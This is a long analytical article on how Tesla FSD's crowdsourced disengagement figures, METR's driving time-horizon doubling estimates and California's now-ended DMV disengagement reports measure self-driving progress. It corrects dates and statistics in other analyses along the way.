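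The overall figure for version 14 suggests the same thing. At 1,950 miles, it is higher than the figures for both 14.2 and 14.3. Version 14.1 could have raised it if it accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of all version 14 miles, which is more than a few drives. The figures may also come from different dates or filters. The number of critical disengagements on 14.1 would probably settle the question, but the post doesn't give it.

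The fall Johnson reported in the tracker's figure is real, but it is weak evidence that Tesla's software got worse. It is safer to leave out version 14.1 and compare 13.2 with the two later versions. In that comparison, miles per critical disengagement rose about fourfold across all roads and three- to fourfold in cities. The gain of five to eight times claimed in the blog analysis is larger than its own average for 13.2 supports.

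### Tesla's claims and outside tests

Tesla has announced how much each version would improve but has not published the baseline figures. The table compares some of these claims with the tracker's data.

| Version | Claimed gain in miles between interventions | Gain in the tracker's miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | 5 to 10 times | Too few miles, because Tesla cancelled the wide release |
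| 12.5 | About 2 times | 1.8 times at first, 1.5 times in later data |
| 12.5.2 | About 3 times | A fall of four-fifths, from 174 to 35 miles |
| 13 | 5 to 6 times | 2.7 times at first, 1.6 times in later data |

Tesla promised that version 13 would bring "5 to 6x improved miles between necessary interventions" compared with 12.5. In early 2025, Electrek used the tracker's data to calculate an increase from 183 miles to 489, or 2.7 times. The later averages in the version table, 273 and 444 miles, give an increase of 1.6 times. Both estimates are well below Tesla's claim, though Tesla may define a necessary intervention more narrowly than owners define a critical disengagement.

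A small sample alone does not explain the fall for version 12.5.2. Electrek had about 2,500 miles of data for it, with one critical disengagement every 35 miles, or around 70 in total. A few owners with difficult routes could still have produced most of them.

In January 2025, Musk shared the tracker's highway figures for version 13.2 and called them "exponential improvement". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, reported that miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 to 724 on highways and from 21 to 40 in cities.

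Those labels are probably wrong. The tracker's city figures for critical disengagements alone are several times higher, at 129 and 217 miles for the same two versions. Electrek's description of the highway figure as miles between disengagements, without the word "critical", fits better. Most of the highway gain came from Tesla replacing its old highway software with the newer system already in use on city streets. In cities, where there was no such replacement, the distance only about doubled. The highway figure fell from 723 to 624 miles within a month, as contributors logged more drives.

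Outside tests have been rarer. AMCI Testing, an American company that evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles in southern California with version 12.5 in 2024 and reported that its drivers had to intervene about once every 13 miles. Owners were then logging a disengagement of any kind every 17 miles on version 12.5.2, compared with every 44 miles in the early data for version 12.5. AMCI's figure is close to the lowest of the owners' figures for all disengagements and far below any of their averages for critical ones. Tesla has since replaced that software several times, so the result is now mainly of historical use.

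### Which way the biases push the figure

Owners choose when to turn FSD on. If they take over before a junction that the car usually gets wrong, or don't use FSD there at all, the tracker's figure will be too high for ordinary driving. Tesla's own data has the same problem. In *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for European approval, Tesla acknowledges that traffic, weather, time of day and road difficulty could all influence when people use FSD, and that it can't fully separate these effects from the system's performance.

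Enthusiasm probably raises the figure as well. Someone who enjoys testing the software is more likely to give it an extra second to correct a mistake. Some enthusiasts seek out hard roads to see what the car will do, which lowers the figure, but most trips are presumably ordinary errands.

Early access creates a stronger bias, especially in a new version's first weeks. The first users are often experienced, and they may live in areas where the software already performs well. ArenaEV relayed a report, citing one former and one current Tesla employee, that the company prioritized training data from Musk's car and from users likely to post videos. If this is true, the earliest results come partly from roads that Tesla prioritized in training. The average would then fall as the version reached other drivers, even if the software got no worse.

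Drivers' caution lowers the tracker's figure for miles between critical disengagements, because some of those takeovers must have been unnecessary. We can't work out how many from crash statistics. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla reports about 6 million miles per serious collision with FSD engaged, roughly 3,000 times the tracker's distance between critical disengagements. Most of the takeovers could have been unnecessary, or drivers could be good at preventing crashes.

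The tracker's monthly results can change substantially without a major software update. The share of drives with no critical disengagement fell from 94.9% in June 2025 to 88.6% in August, then recovered to 95.0% in September. The share with at least one therefore more than doubled before falling back. These changes occurred between the release of version 13 in late 2024 and version 14 in October 2025. Changes in the mix of contributors, cars and roads could all have affected the results.

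Biases that stay the same from one version to the next don't affect the growth rate, but drivers' trust does, because it grows as the software improves.

Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, described this happening to him in *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent*. He had tested every version and warned readers for a decade to stay alert. After a few weeks with version 14, he often drove hundreds of miles without intervening and noticed that he was paying less attention. He pointed out that at 2,000 miles per critical disengagement, a driver may go 30 to 40 hours without one. According to research he cited, drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after taking back control.

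An inattentive driver may fail to notice and log the car drifting over a line or rolling through a stop sign. The same mistake would have counted as a critical disengagement two versions earlier, when the driver was watching closely. This change in drivers could explain part of the fourfold gain since version 13.2, although there is no good way to tell how much.

### The intervention-free counter

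In May 2026 Tesla gave owners a new reason not to take over: version 14.3.3 displays the distance driven since the last intervention and records the owner's longest streak, according to TeslaOracle. The counter resets when the driver takes the wheel, brakes, or accelerates to escape a dangerous situation. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that the feature "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". The update also asks drivers to select a reason after each takeover, and Tesla could use their answers to publish a much larger version of the tracker's data.

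InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reported that an owner named David Moss had reached 25,000 miles by August. At version 14.3's average of 1,750 miles and a constant failure rate, the chance of driving that far without a critical disengagement is less than one in a million, and Moss's streak also had to be free of ordinary takeovers. Some drivers will have far easier roads than the average contributor, and the longest streak among many thousands of owners will be exceptional. But Moss's tolerance of the car's mistakes must also explain part of the streak. In one of his videos, the car drives over a large pothole and then past a do-not-enter sign to reach a parking space.

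Some owners have also found ways to take control without ending a streak, though these make the drive more dangerous. InsideEVs describes drivers who unbuckle their seat belts while moving to make the car pull over, or who press the "park" button, in some cases at highway speed.

The tracker doesn't use Tesla's counter, and its contributors can still log takeovers. But an owner who wants to protect a 5,000-mile streak has less reason to take over. Tesla introduced the counter while contributors were still logging version 14.3, so it could have raised that version's average slightly. It could affect later versions more, because more people will have driven them with a streak to protect.

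## How fast the Tesla figure has doubled

In July 2025 METR estimated that Tesla's time horizon was doubling about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every 2 to 6 months. The driving horizon grew much more slowly than those in the other domains METR measured, although METR saw no sign that it was levelling off.

METR has given two other figures for roughly the same data. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in an earlier draft, *Cross-domain time horizon*, that Tesla had improved "only 6x in 3 years", while performance on math contests had improved about 50-fold in one year. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings, so Tesla's horizon would have doubled about every 14 months. METR's thread announcing the final results gave doubling times of 2.5 to 17 months across nine benchmarks. If that range includes Tesla, Tesla's doubling time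 was at most 17 months.

Over three years, a doubling time of 14 months gives a 6-fold gain, 17 months gives 4.3-fold, and 20 months gives 3.5-fold. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any rate that rounds to 0.6 doublings a year means a doubling time of about 18 to 22 months. Kwa called his draft preliminary and warned of possible data problems. He may also have compared the first version with the last, while the final post used a fitted line.

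The choice of versions to compare can alone produce a difference of this size. Version 10.12.2 drove 128 miles per critical disengagement in May 2022. If the comparison ends with the average for version 13.2 (444 miles, released in late 2024), the distance doubled every 17 months. If it ends with release 13.2.9 (395 miles, May 2025), the distance doubled every 22 months.

### How a doubling time is fitted

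Suppose the distance between failures grows exponentially, starting at M₀ and doubling every D months. After t months it is M = M₀ × 2^(t/D). Taking logarithms gives

ln M = ln M₀ + (ln 2 / D) × t

which is a straight line when ln M is plotted against the date. A least-squares fit finds the slope b, and the doubling time is D = ln 2 / b. For two versions released T months apart, this reduces to D = T × ln 2 / ln(M₂/M₁).

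METR first discarded every system that did not beat all earlier ones, because it wanted the trend for the best system available at each date. It then fitted a linear spline, a line that can bend. For most benchmarks, it measured the doubling time between the points where the line reached task lengths near the benchmark's shortest and longest. The Tesla data have no list of tasks, and METR didn't specify which part of the line it used for Tesla.

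Keeping only record-setters can let one lucky average strongly affect the result. If we apply this rule to the version averages in the previous section, the records are 10.12.2, 11.4.4, 12.5, 13.2 and 14.1, and a line through them gives a doubling time of 8 months. Versions 14.2 and 14.3 are excluded because neither beat the 9,263 miles of 14.1, even though owners tested them far more thoroughly. Without 14.1, both count as records and the doubling time rises to 12 months. METR's minimum mileage might have excluded 14.1.

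The Tesla records also cover only one company, whereas METR compares software systems from every major developer. A commenter on Kwa's draft objected that the best system matters for a trend like this, and that Waymo's figures would be closer to the best system's.

### Roth's six points

Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* fitted a line to data up to June 2026, using five individual releases and the overall average for version 14. The fit gave the latest point full weight, the one before it half, the next a quarter, and so on. The resulting doubling time was 0.97 years.

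The last two points both come from version 14 and carry about three-quarters of the weight, so this figure mostly reflects the jump from version 13. With equal weights, the doubling time is 14 months. With only the first four points, it is 21 months, close to METR's result, which also predates version 14.

However, the dates in Roth's code are wrong. The code places version 12.6.4 in mid-2023, but no version 12 reached ordinary customers until 2024. Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.32.20 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.8)* (2025) dates 12.6.4 to 17 February 2025. The same site's *FSD Beta 11.4.4 (2023.7.20) Official Tesla Release Notes* (2023) dates 11.4.4 to 19 June 2023, a year later than the code does.

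For the other releases, Tesla North (2022) reported that Tesla employees received version 10.12.2 in late May 2022, and Fortune (2025) dated 13.2.9 to May 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.45.10 Release Notes* (2026) reported that 14.2.2.5 was rolling out in mid-February 2026.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Date in Roth's code | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
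| 11.4.4 | 208 | Mid-2022 | June 2023 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | Mid-2023 | February 2025 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | Mid-2024 | May 2025 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Late 2025 | February 2026 |
| All of version 14 | 1,950 | March 2026 | June 2026 |

The last corrected date is when Roth read the figure. The figure covers miles that owners drove from October 2025 onwards, so an earlier date would also be reasonable. An earlier date would hardly change the result with equal weights, but it would make the recent growth look faster.

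Refitting the same averages with the corrected dates gives these doubling times:

| Points in the fit | Roth's dates | Corrected dates |
|---|---|---|
| All six, recent ones weighted most | 12 months | 9 months |
| All six, equal weights | 14 months | 14 months |
| All except 12.6.4, equal weights | 15 months | 14 months |
| All except the version 14 average, equal weights | 17 months | 18 months |
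| First four, equal weights | 21 months | 30 months |
| First four except 12.6.4, equal weights | 20 months | 22 months |

The errors nearly cancel when all six points are weighted equally, because they shortened the time between the early releases and lengthened the time between the later ones, while the whole series still covers about four years. The corrected series grows more slowly at first and then faster. The distance increased almost fivefold in the 13 months between version 13.2.9 and the version 14 average, a doubling time of about 6 months.

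Version 12.6.4 arguably shouldn't be in the series. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.6 is a scaled-down version of FSD v13* (2025), Tesla made it for cars whose older computer could not run version 13. Newer cars already had better software by then, so METR's rule would exclude it. Without it, the figure for releases before version 14 doubles every 22 months, which supports METR's 20-month doubling time as a description of the data available in July 2025.

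### How uncertain the doubling time is

The equal-weight slope with corrected dates is 0.58 a year in natural-log units, with a standard error of 0.16. Fitting a slope and a starting level to six points leaves only four degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter around the line, so a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, from 0.13 to 1.04.

These slopes correspond to doubling times of 64 months and 8 months. The interval is lopsided because the doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, so a slope near zero gives a very long doubling time. Leaving out release 12.6.4 narrows the interval to between 9 and 33 months, despite the loss of a data point, because it lies so far below the line.

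Roth's dates made the trend look much more certain. With equal weights, they give an interval of 10 to 22 months. Roth's post reports an R² of 0.93 for an improvement curve of 93 releases, meaning that the line accounts for 93% of the variation. That figure probably comes from an equal-weight fit to the six points alone, which also gives 0.93. With the corrected dates, that fit's R² falls to 0.76.

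Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the six measurements were independent, but the version 14 average includes the drives on 14.2.2.5. They also don't account for changes in who contributes data and how readily those drivers take over.

The figure for a single release can change too. Fortune reported about 340 miles per critical disengagement for 13.2.9 in July 2025, and Roth's later figure is 395. That change alone would shorten the doubling time between 10.12.2 and 13.2.9 from 25 months to 22.

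The straight line assumes steady exponential growth. METR's page of software measurements reports that an exponential fitted its 2019 to 2025 results much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, but six Tesla averages can't distinguish exponential growth from a long plateau followed by a jump.

### The monthly record

Roth's code also includes the tracker's share of drives without a critical disengagement for each of the 52 months from February 2022 to May 2026. Roth plotted these figures but did not use them to estimate growth. Taking minus the natural logarithm of each share, as before, gives critical disengagements per drive. If drives stay about the same length, drives per critical disengagement should double at the same rate as miles per critical disengagement.

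A line through all 52 months gives a doubling time of about 16 months, close to the result from the six averages. But the line describes the path badly:

| Month | Drives without a critical disengagement | Drives per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 61.9% | 2 |
| February 2023 | 94.3% | 17 |
| November 2023 | 82.2% | 5 |
| September 2025 | 95.0% | 19 |
| December 2025 | 99.2% | 125 |
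| May 2026 | 98.2% | 55 |

Almost all the improvement came in two bursts, one in the first year and one after version 14 arrived. At the rate fitted from February 2023 to September 2025, the figure would take about six years to double, which is hardly distinguishable from no growth. The figure has fallen by more than half since December 2025, but it remains well above any value before version 14.

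The monthly shares include cars still running older software, so they understate progress in the newest versions. Changes in who contributed probably explain part of the first burst, when the tracker was new, and part of the fall in late 2023. Still, a single doubling time for 2022 to 2026 averages over long periods in which owners recorded little or no improvement.

### Which miles and which takeovers

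The growth rate also depends on what the tracker counts. The next table compares version 13.2, from late 2024, with versions 14.2 and 14.3, which came about 12 and 16 months later. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reported the start of version 14.3's release. The distances for all disengagements are estimated from the shares of drives, as in the conversion to time horizons above.

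| Measure | 13.2 | 14.2 | 14.3 | Doubling time to 14.2 | Doubling time to 14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | 444 | 1,642 | 1,750 | 6 months | 8 months |
| Miles per critical disengagement, city | 217 | 696 | 853 | 7 months | 8 months |
| Miles per disengagement of any kind | 72 | 98 | 40 | 27 months | None: the distance fell |

City and total miles give similar results here. Over the longer period from version 12.3 to 14.3, miles per critical disengagement grew by a factor of 9.9 on all roads and 7 in cities, which makes the city doubling time about 17% longer.

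The growth rate depends far more on whether one counts only critical disengagements or all of them. METR didn't specify which it counted, so it isn't clear which of these growth rates extends its 20-month figure. If METR counted all disengagements, version 14 has brought slow growth at best.

### New software and new computers

Tesla changed how its software works during this period. Versions 10 and 11 relied heavily on rules that engineers had written by hand. Version 12 introduced an end-to-end neural network for city driving. The network learns from examples of driving how to turn camera images into steering, braking and acceleration.

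Hetzner reported that Tesla extended the network to highways at the end of September 2024. Tesla Oracle (2024) described a wide release in mid-November, when about 7% of the cars sending data to one tracking service had installed it. The tracker's average for version 12.5 therefore combines two highway systems.

Musk called the figures exponential. The gains from version 12.5 to 13.2 took roughly half a year, so the highway figure doubled about every two months and the city figure about every six and a half months. Hetzner pointed out that the highway gain looks much more linear if the comparison starts after Tesla replaced the old highway software.

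A line fitted across such a change includes the one-time gain from replacing a weaker system. A measure of the best available system should count that gain, just as METR's software trend includes changes in how developers build their models. But two or three such changes in four years are too few to show how often to expect them.

Better onboard computers raise the same issue. Versions 13 and 14 run only on Tesla's newer computer, so the gain reflects both better software and better hardware. In older cars, miles per critical disengagement rose only from 208 on version 11.4.4 to 209 on 12.6.4, over 20 months. Some drives on 11.4.4 may have been in newer cars, but the comparison suggests that the trend for the best Tesla is a poor guide to progress in a car someone already owns.

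### Extending the line

Roth extended the weighted trend to estimate when Tesla might match Waymo's record at the time Waymo removed its safety drivers. Roth put that record at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements and converted it to 48,000 miles on all roads. Version 14's average of 1,950 miles would have to rise 24.6-fold, or double 4.6 times. At 0.97 years per doubling, Tesla would reach 48,000 miles around 2031. Roth's 90% range is 2030 to 2033.

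That range is much too narrow because it depends on the weights and the incorrect dates being right. With equal weights and the corrected dates, the 90% interval for the doubling time is about 9 to 35 months. At those rates, Tesla would go from 1,950 miles in June 2026 to 48,000 miles between late 2029 and 2040. Roth acknowledges in the post that the prediction interval for the distance widens to about two orders of magnitude by 2032, but the published code produces a narrower interval, with an upper limit about 17 times the lower.

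The conversion to all roads also makes the target look closer. In city miles alone, version 14.3 would have to improve from 853 miles to 30,000, a factor of 35, which adds half a doubling, or about six months at Roth's rate. The figures for Tesla and Waymo also use different definitions of a disengagement, so reaching the target would not show that Tesla's cars were as reliable as Waymo's.

Roth's dates for individual states are no better supported, because Roth applies the national growth rate to each state's current average. California's projected date of 2033 or later therefore reflects its lower starting average, not a separate growth trend.

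### Whether driving has caught up with software

METR's software trend has sped up as well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the newer title of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. As *METR Time Horizons* notes, only six data points supported the faster rate at first, but measurements of newer models later confirmed it.

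In January 2026, METR used its larger set of 228 tasks to estimate a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In March, METR corrected an error that had made some recent horizons too long, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. Later estimates are closer to four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and in June, Anthropic estimated about four months for the trend.

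| Period | Tesla, miles per critical disengagement | Software, 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Full series | 14 months (since 2022) | 6.5 months (since 2019) |
| Since 2023 | 11 months (from version 11.4.4) | 4.3 months |
| Most recent | 6 to 8 months (from version 13) | 3 to 4 months (since 2024) |

The time horizons for driving and software are both doubling faster than before, and software's still doubles roughly twice as fast. In July 2025, METR reported doubling times of about 20 months for driving and four months for recent software models, a fivefold difference. Measured by critical disengagements, Tesla's version 14 has narrowed the gap in growth rates but not closed it. Even the fast end of the 95% interval for Tesla's doubling time, 8 months, is about twice the recent figure for software.

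The software figures also depend on METR's choices, but less than Tesla's figure depends on the choices behind it. When METR changed its tasks and testing system, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. By comparison, Tesla's doubling time ranges from 6 months to over 20 under different reasonable choices. The newest software results are also uncertain because METR's existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

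The narrowing depends heavily on a single jump. Miles per critical disengagement rose only 7% from version 14.2 to version 14.3, and at that pace doubling would take several years. If version 14's average were still 1,950 miles in June 2027, the doubling time measured from version 13.2.9 would rise from 6 months to 11 months.

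## California's disengagement reports and why they ended

METR based its driving trend on Tesla because Waymo did not publish the data it needed. However, California published yearly disengagement figures for Waymo and every other company that tested self-driving cars on the state's roads. These figures look more reliable than Tesla owners' logs because they come from trained drivers, state law defined a disengagement, and the companies had to report. At face value, they show Waymo improving much more slowly than Tesla, even though Waymo was the company that removed the driver from its cars.

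### What companies had to report

*Section 227.50* of the California Code of Regulations counted switching off autonomous mode as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, a disengagement was any shutdown of the automation needed to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

This is close to the Tesla tracker's definition of a critical disengagement, but it also includes detected faults. In the 60-mile log at the start, the red light would count, but steering into the turning lane and braking for the van would not.

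Each company had to report by 1 January on the 12 months to the end of November, so the figures for 2025 begin in December 2024. The company described in plain language what had caused each disengagement, and recorded the type of road and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It reported mileage only as a monthly total for each car, without separating it by type of road. Readers could therefore count a company's disengagements on freeways but couldn't calculate its freeway miles per disengagement.

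The rule applied only to companies with testing permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions: driving on private roads or in other states, simulation, systems below SAE Level 3, and all driving under a deployment permit. A deployment permit lets a company offer its cars commercially, so the reports left out Waymo's paid driverless rides.

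The reports excluded driving by Tesla owners because of the Level 3 threshold, although Tesla itself held a testing permit. For 2019 it reported a single 12-mile drive around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements, according to the insurance publication Claims Journal. The next year Tesla was one of 34 permit holders that reported no testing (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

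### What four companies reported

The table shows miles per disengagement for Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Nuro. Cruise was General Motors' self-driving company, and California suspended its driverless permits in 2023. Nuro supplies the technology for a robotaxi that Uber plans to offer.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 | – | – |
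| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 |
| 2024 | Below 19,234 | – | Below 60,682 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

Waymo's first two figures come from *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), a Robohub article by self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton. Crowe compiled the figures for 2019 and 2020 from the state's data. Cruise's 2018 figure is calculated from Claims Journal's report that its average rose 134% in 2019. The last two rows come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plan to limit its legal liability, but its averages agree with the mileages and disengagement counts it lists. It reports that Waymo's and Zoox's averages improved in 2025 but doesn't give their 2024 averages.

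Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose 3.4-fold between 2017 and 2025, or one doubling every four and a half years. All of that growth came before 2021. The average doubled every 15 months from 2017 to 2020, and by 2025 it was 36% below its 2020 level.

Tesla's average miles between critical disengagements doubled about every 14 months over four years. If both series measured ability, Tesla would have improved almost four times as fast as Waymo. Yet in early 2020 most of the cars in Waymo's small Phoenix service still had safety drivers. Waymo now carries paying passengers without them, while Tesla's owners still have to watch the road.

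Some of the fall in Waymo's miles per disengagement since 2020 may be due to chance. The 2020 average comes from only 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles, in a year when the pandemic stopped much of the testing. If we treat disengagements as independent, as before, the 95% interval is about 19,600 to 48,400 miles for 2020 and 16,600 to 22,400 miles for 2025, when there were 174 disengagements in 3.3 million miles. If the true rate had been the same in both years, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 15.

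However, chance can't explain the lack of strong growth. The top of the 2025 interval is only 14% above the bottom of the 2020 interval, so Waymo's test cars drove at most slightly farther between reported disengagements in 2025 than in 2020.

The other companies' records vary widely. Cruise's average doubled every 10 months from 2018 to 2020. Zoox's hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, then rose 37-fold in five years, doubling every 11 or 12 months. Nuro's fell to about an eighth of its 2020 level.

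### Higher figures for Waymo

The table leaves out 2021 to 2023 because the figures in Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, appear to be wrong. The paper lists Waymo at 36,908 miles per disengagement in 2021, 48,712 in 2022 and 59,996 in 2023, and cites the California reports as its source.

Their 2020 figures for Waymo and Cruise match Crowe's exactly. For Pony.ai, another company testing in California, they report 199,507 miles driven that year, while Crowe reports 225,496.

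The 2023 figures have a bigger problem, because the total for three companies is higher than the state's total for all of them. Chen and colleagues give Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai a combined 9.83 million miles. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) cites the state's total of 9,068,861 miles for all the companies testing in California that year.

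The error probably comes from Waymo's mileage. The paper gives it as 7,139,492 for 2023, and elsewhere cites a safety study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. If the first number came from that study, the paper divided those miles by disengagements from a different set of drives.

An average of 60,000 miles in 2023 would also mean that Waymo's figure fell by more than two-thirds the following year. The paper also miscalculates the improvement in its own numbers as about 19% a year, but doubling between 2020 and 2023 takes 26%.

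These errors affect the paper's conclusions about safety. Chen and colleagues estimate that 2% to 8% of Waymo's critical disengagements would have ended in a collision if nobody had intervened. At 60,000 miles per disengagement, that is one potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles, a lower rate than their figure for human drivers of about one every 480,000 miles. At Waymo's 2025 average, the same percentages give one every 240,000 to 960,000 miles, so the cars could crash more or less often than human drivers.

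### Why the average can fall while the cars improve

The simplest reason is that a company's reports stop including its best driving. Suppose a company tests for a million miles in districts it knows well, with one disengagement every 50,000 miles, and for 200,000 miles in a new city, with one every 5,000 miles. It reports 60 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, an average of one every 20,000 miles.

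The next year, the company's cars become twice as reliable in both places, but it now has a deployment permit for the familiar districts and stops testing there. Its report covers only the new city, where it has 20 disengagements in 200,000 miles. Its average has halved to 10,000 miles per disengagement, although the cars improved in both places.

The amount of driving in the reports varied widely from year to year. Companies drove over 9 million test miles in both 2023 and 2025, but only 4,498,066 in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The department gave no reason for the drop. Cruise's suspension probably explains part of it, and driving that moved to deployment permits may explain more.

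Driverless testing, by contrast, can raise the average. All the test cars had safety drivers until 2019, and the first driverless data came out in 2021. Juliussen (2024) writes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that only hardware and software problems cause disengagements in a driverless car, and that companies report few of them. A cautious safety driver may take over from a car that would have coped, but a driverless car has no one at the wheel to do this. In 2024 about 12% of test miles were driverless. A company that does more of its testing without safety drivers could raise its average without changing its software.

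A new vehicle or a harder route can lower the average. Waymo said in 2021, a day after its best result came out, that the rate in any one year could not predict real-world performance because its testing covered different vehicles, software and environments.

Nuro's test mileage fell by a quarter in 2025 while its disengagements rose from 103 to 244. Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence that the company wasn't ready to carry passengers. But Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid that year, and early tests of a new vehicle should produce more disengagements. The average miles per disengagement can't show on its own whether the technology got worse or the tests got harder.

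### Which takeovers reach the report

Companies also had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Templeton explained in Robohub that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many of their takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Waymo replays these moments in a simulator to see what the car would have done next. The replay may show that nothing was wrong, that another driver caused the problem, or that the car was about to do something undesirable but harmless. It may also show a collision, or a dangerous move that would have caused one if someone had been in the way.

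A company's drivers might take control 100 times in a million miles for what seem to be safety reasons. The company could report all 100, for an average of 10,000 miles between disengagements. If simulator replays showed that 80 were unnecessary, it could argue that safety had required only 20, which would raise the average to 50,000 miles. The regulation didn't say whether a company should judge by what the driver knew at the time or by what the simulator showed later.

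Waymo appears to have included some unnecessary takeovers in its reports. Templeton wrote that its distance between "necessary interventions" was much longer than the 11,000 miles it reported for 2018, though Waymo had not published the longer figure for a long time. Cruise described its 2020 average as miles per "reportable disengagement", which suggests that its drivers also made takeovers that didn't count as reportable.

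The count is also complicated by the checks a self-driving car constantly runs on its own software. During testing, engineers often set the car to hand control to the human driver when a check fails, even if the rest of the software could have handled the problem. A company that adds more checks may therefore report more failures even though its car has become safer.

Apple's figures suggest how much reporting choices can matter. Its average rose from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, when it also cut its test mileage sharply. In 2020 the average rose only to 145. It seems much more likely that Apple changed what it reported or where it tested than that its car became 100 times better in a year.

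Publishing the averages could also affect safety drivers. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagements created an "odd incentive", because safety drivers would feel pressure when deciding what to do. Tesla's streak counter puts similar pressure on owners, who, unlike test drivers, aren't trained to ignore that pressure.

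### Zoox and Waymo in 2025

Zoox drove about three times as far per disengagement as Waymo in 2025, and chance doesn't explain the gap. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but the 95% interval for its average runs from about 39,300 to 99,300 miles, far above Waymo's.

In 2020, Waymo's average was 18 times Zoox's. If these averages measured ability, Zoox would have improved 58 times as much as Waymo by 2025. That is hard to believe, because Waymo built a commercial driverless service during those years.

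Both companies had tested in San Francisco and in quieter suburbs by 2020, so a different mix of roads could account for part of the gap. Waymo's deployment permit could also contribute, because it takes the company's most established driving out of the average. Differences in the vehicles and software that each company was testing could contribute too. Zoox may also have excluded more takeovers after reviewing them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

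The reports can't show how much each of these contributed. Comparing the two companies on the same type of road would help, but the mileage isn't broken down by road type. Reading the descriptions of all 194 disengagements would help establish whether the companies reported similar events, though not what they left out.

Zoox's cars have surely improved since 2020, because route choice alone can't easily explain a 37-fold gain. Their average of 60,682 miles between disengagements, over more than a million miles, is good by the reports' standards. But these figures aren't evidence that Zoox's cars drive better than Waymo's.

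The department had warned from early on against using the figures this way. In 2020 its spokesman said that companies tested in different ways, places and conditions, and that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology.

### How the rule ended

Companies had objected to the reports for years, though some also used them for publicity. In January 2020 Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. In February 2021, as Crowe reported, Cruise announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement over the year and had none in the final three months. Cruise described this as a tenfold improvement.

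Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous. He argued that the companies complained that the numbers lacked context but failed to explain their own disengagements adequately.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published a draft of its new rules in April 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco in June. Manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies attended, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The department revised the draft twice and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026.

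The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* credits the industry with the decision to drop disengagement reports. Manufacturers had jointly opposed any expansion of the reports. They argued that disengagements overlapped with two other measures, system failures and immobilised vehicles. They also argued that disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the three, because test drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons. The department agreed, writing that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

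This is a fair criticism of the averages, but the department's account of its old rule doesn't match the regulation. The department describes the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, they were reporting more than the law required, perhaps to avoid being accused of hiding something.

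Clearer instructions might have solved that problem. In 2020, Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive argued that policymakers should specify more precisely when a safety driver should take over.

### What California collects instead

The new rules replace the annual report with several measures that vary with the company's permit. The table draws on California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the definitions in the *Final Statement of Reasons*.

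| Measure | What counts | Safety-driver testing | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly | – | Quarterly, mainly Level 3 cars |
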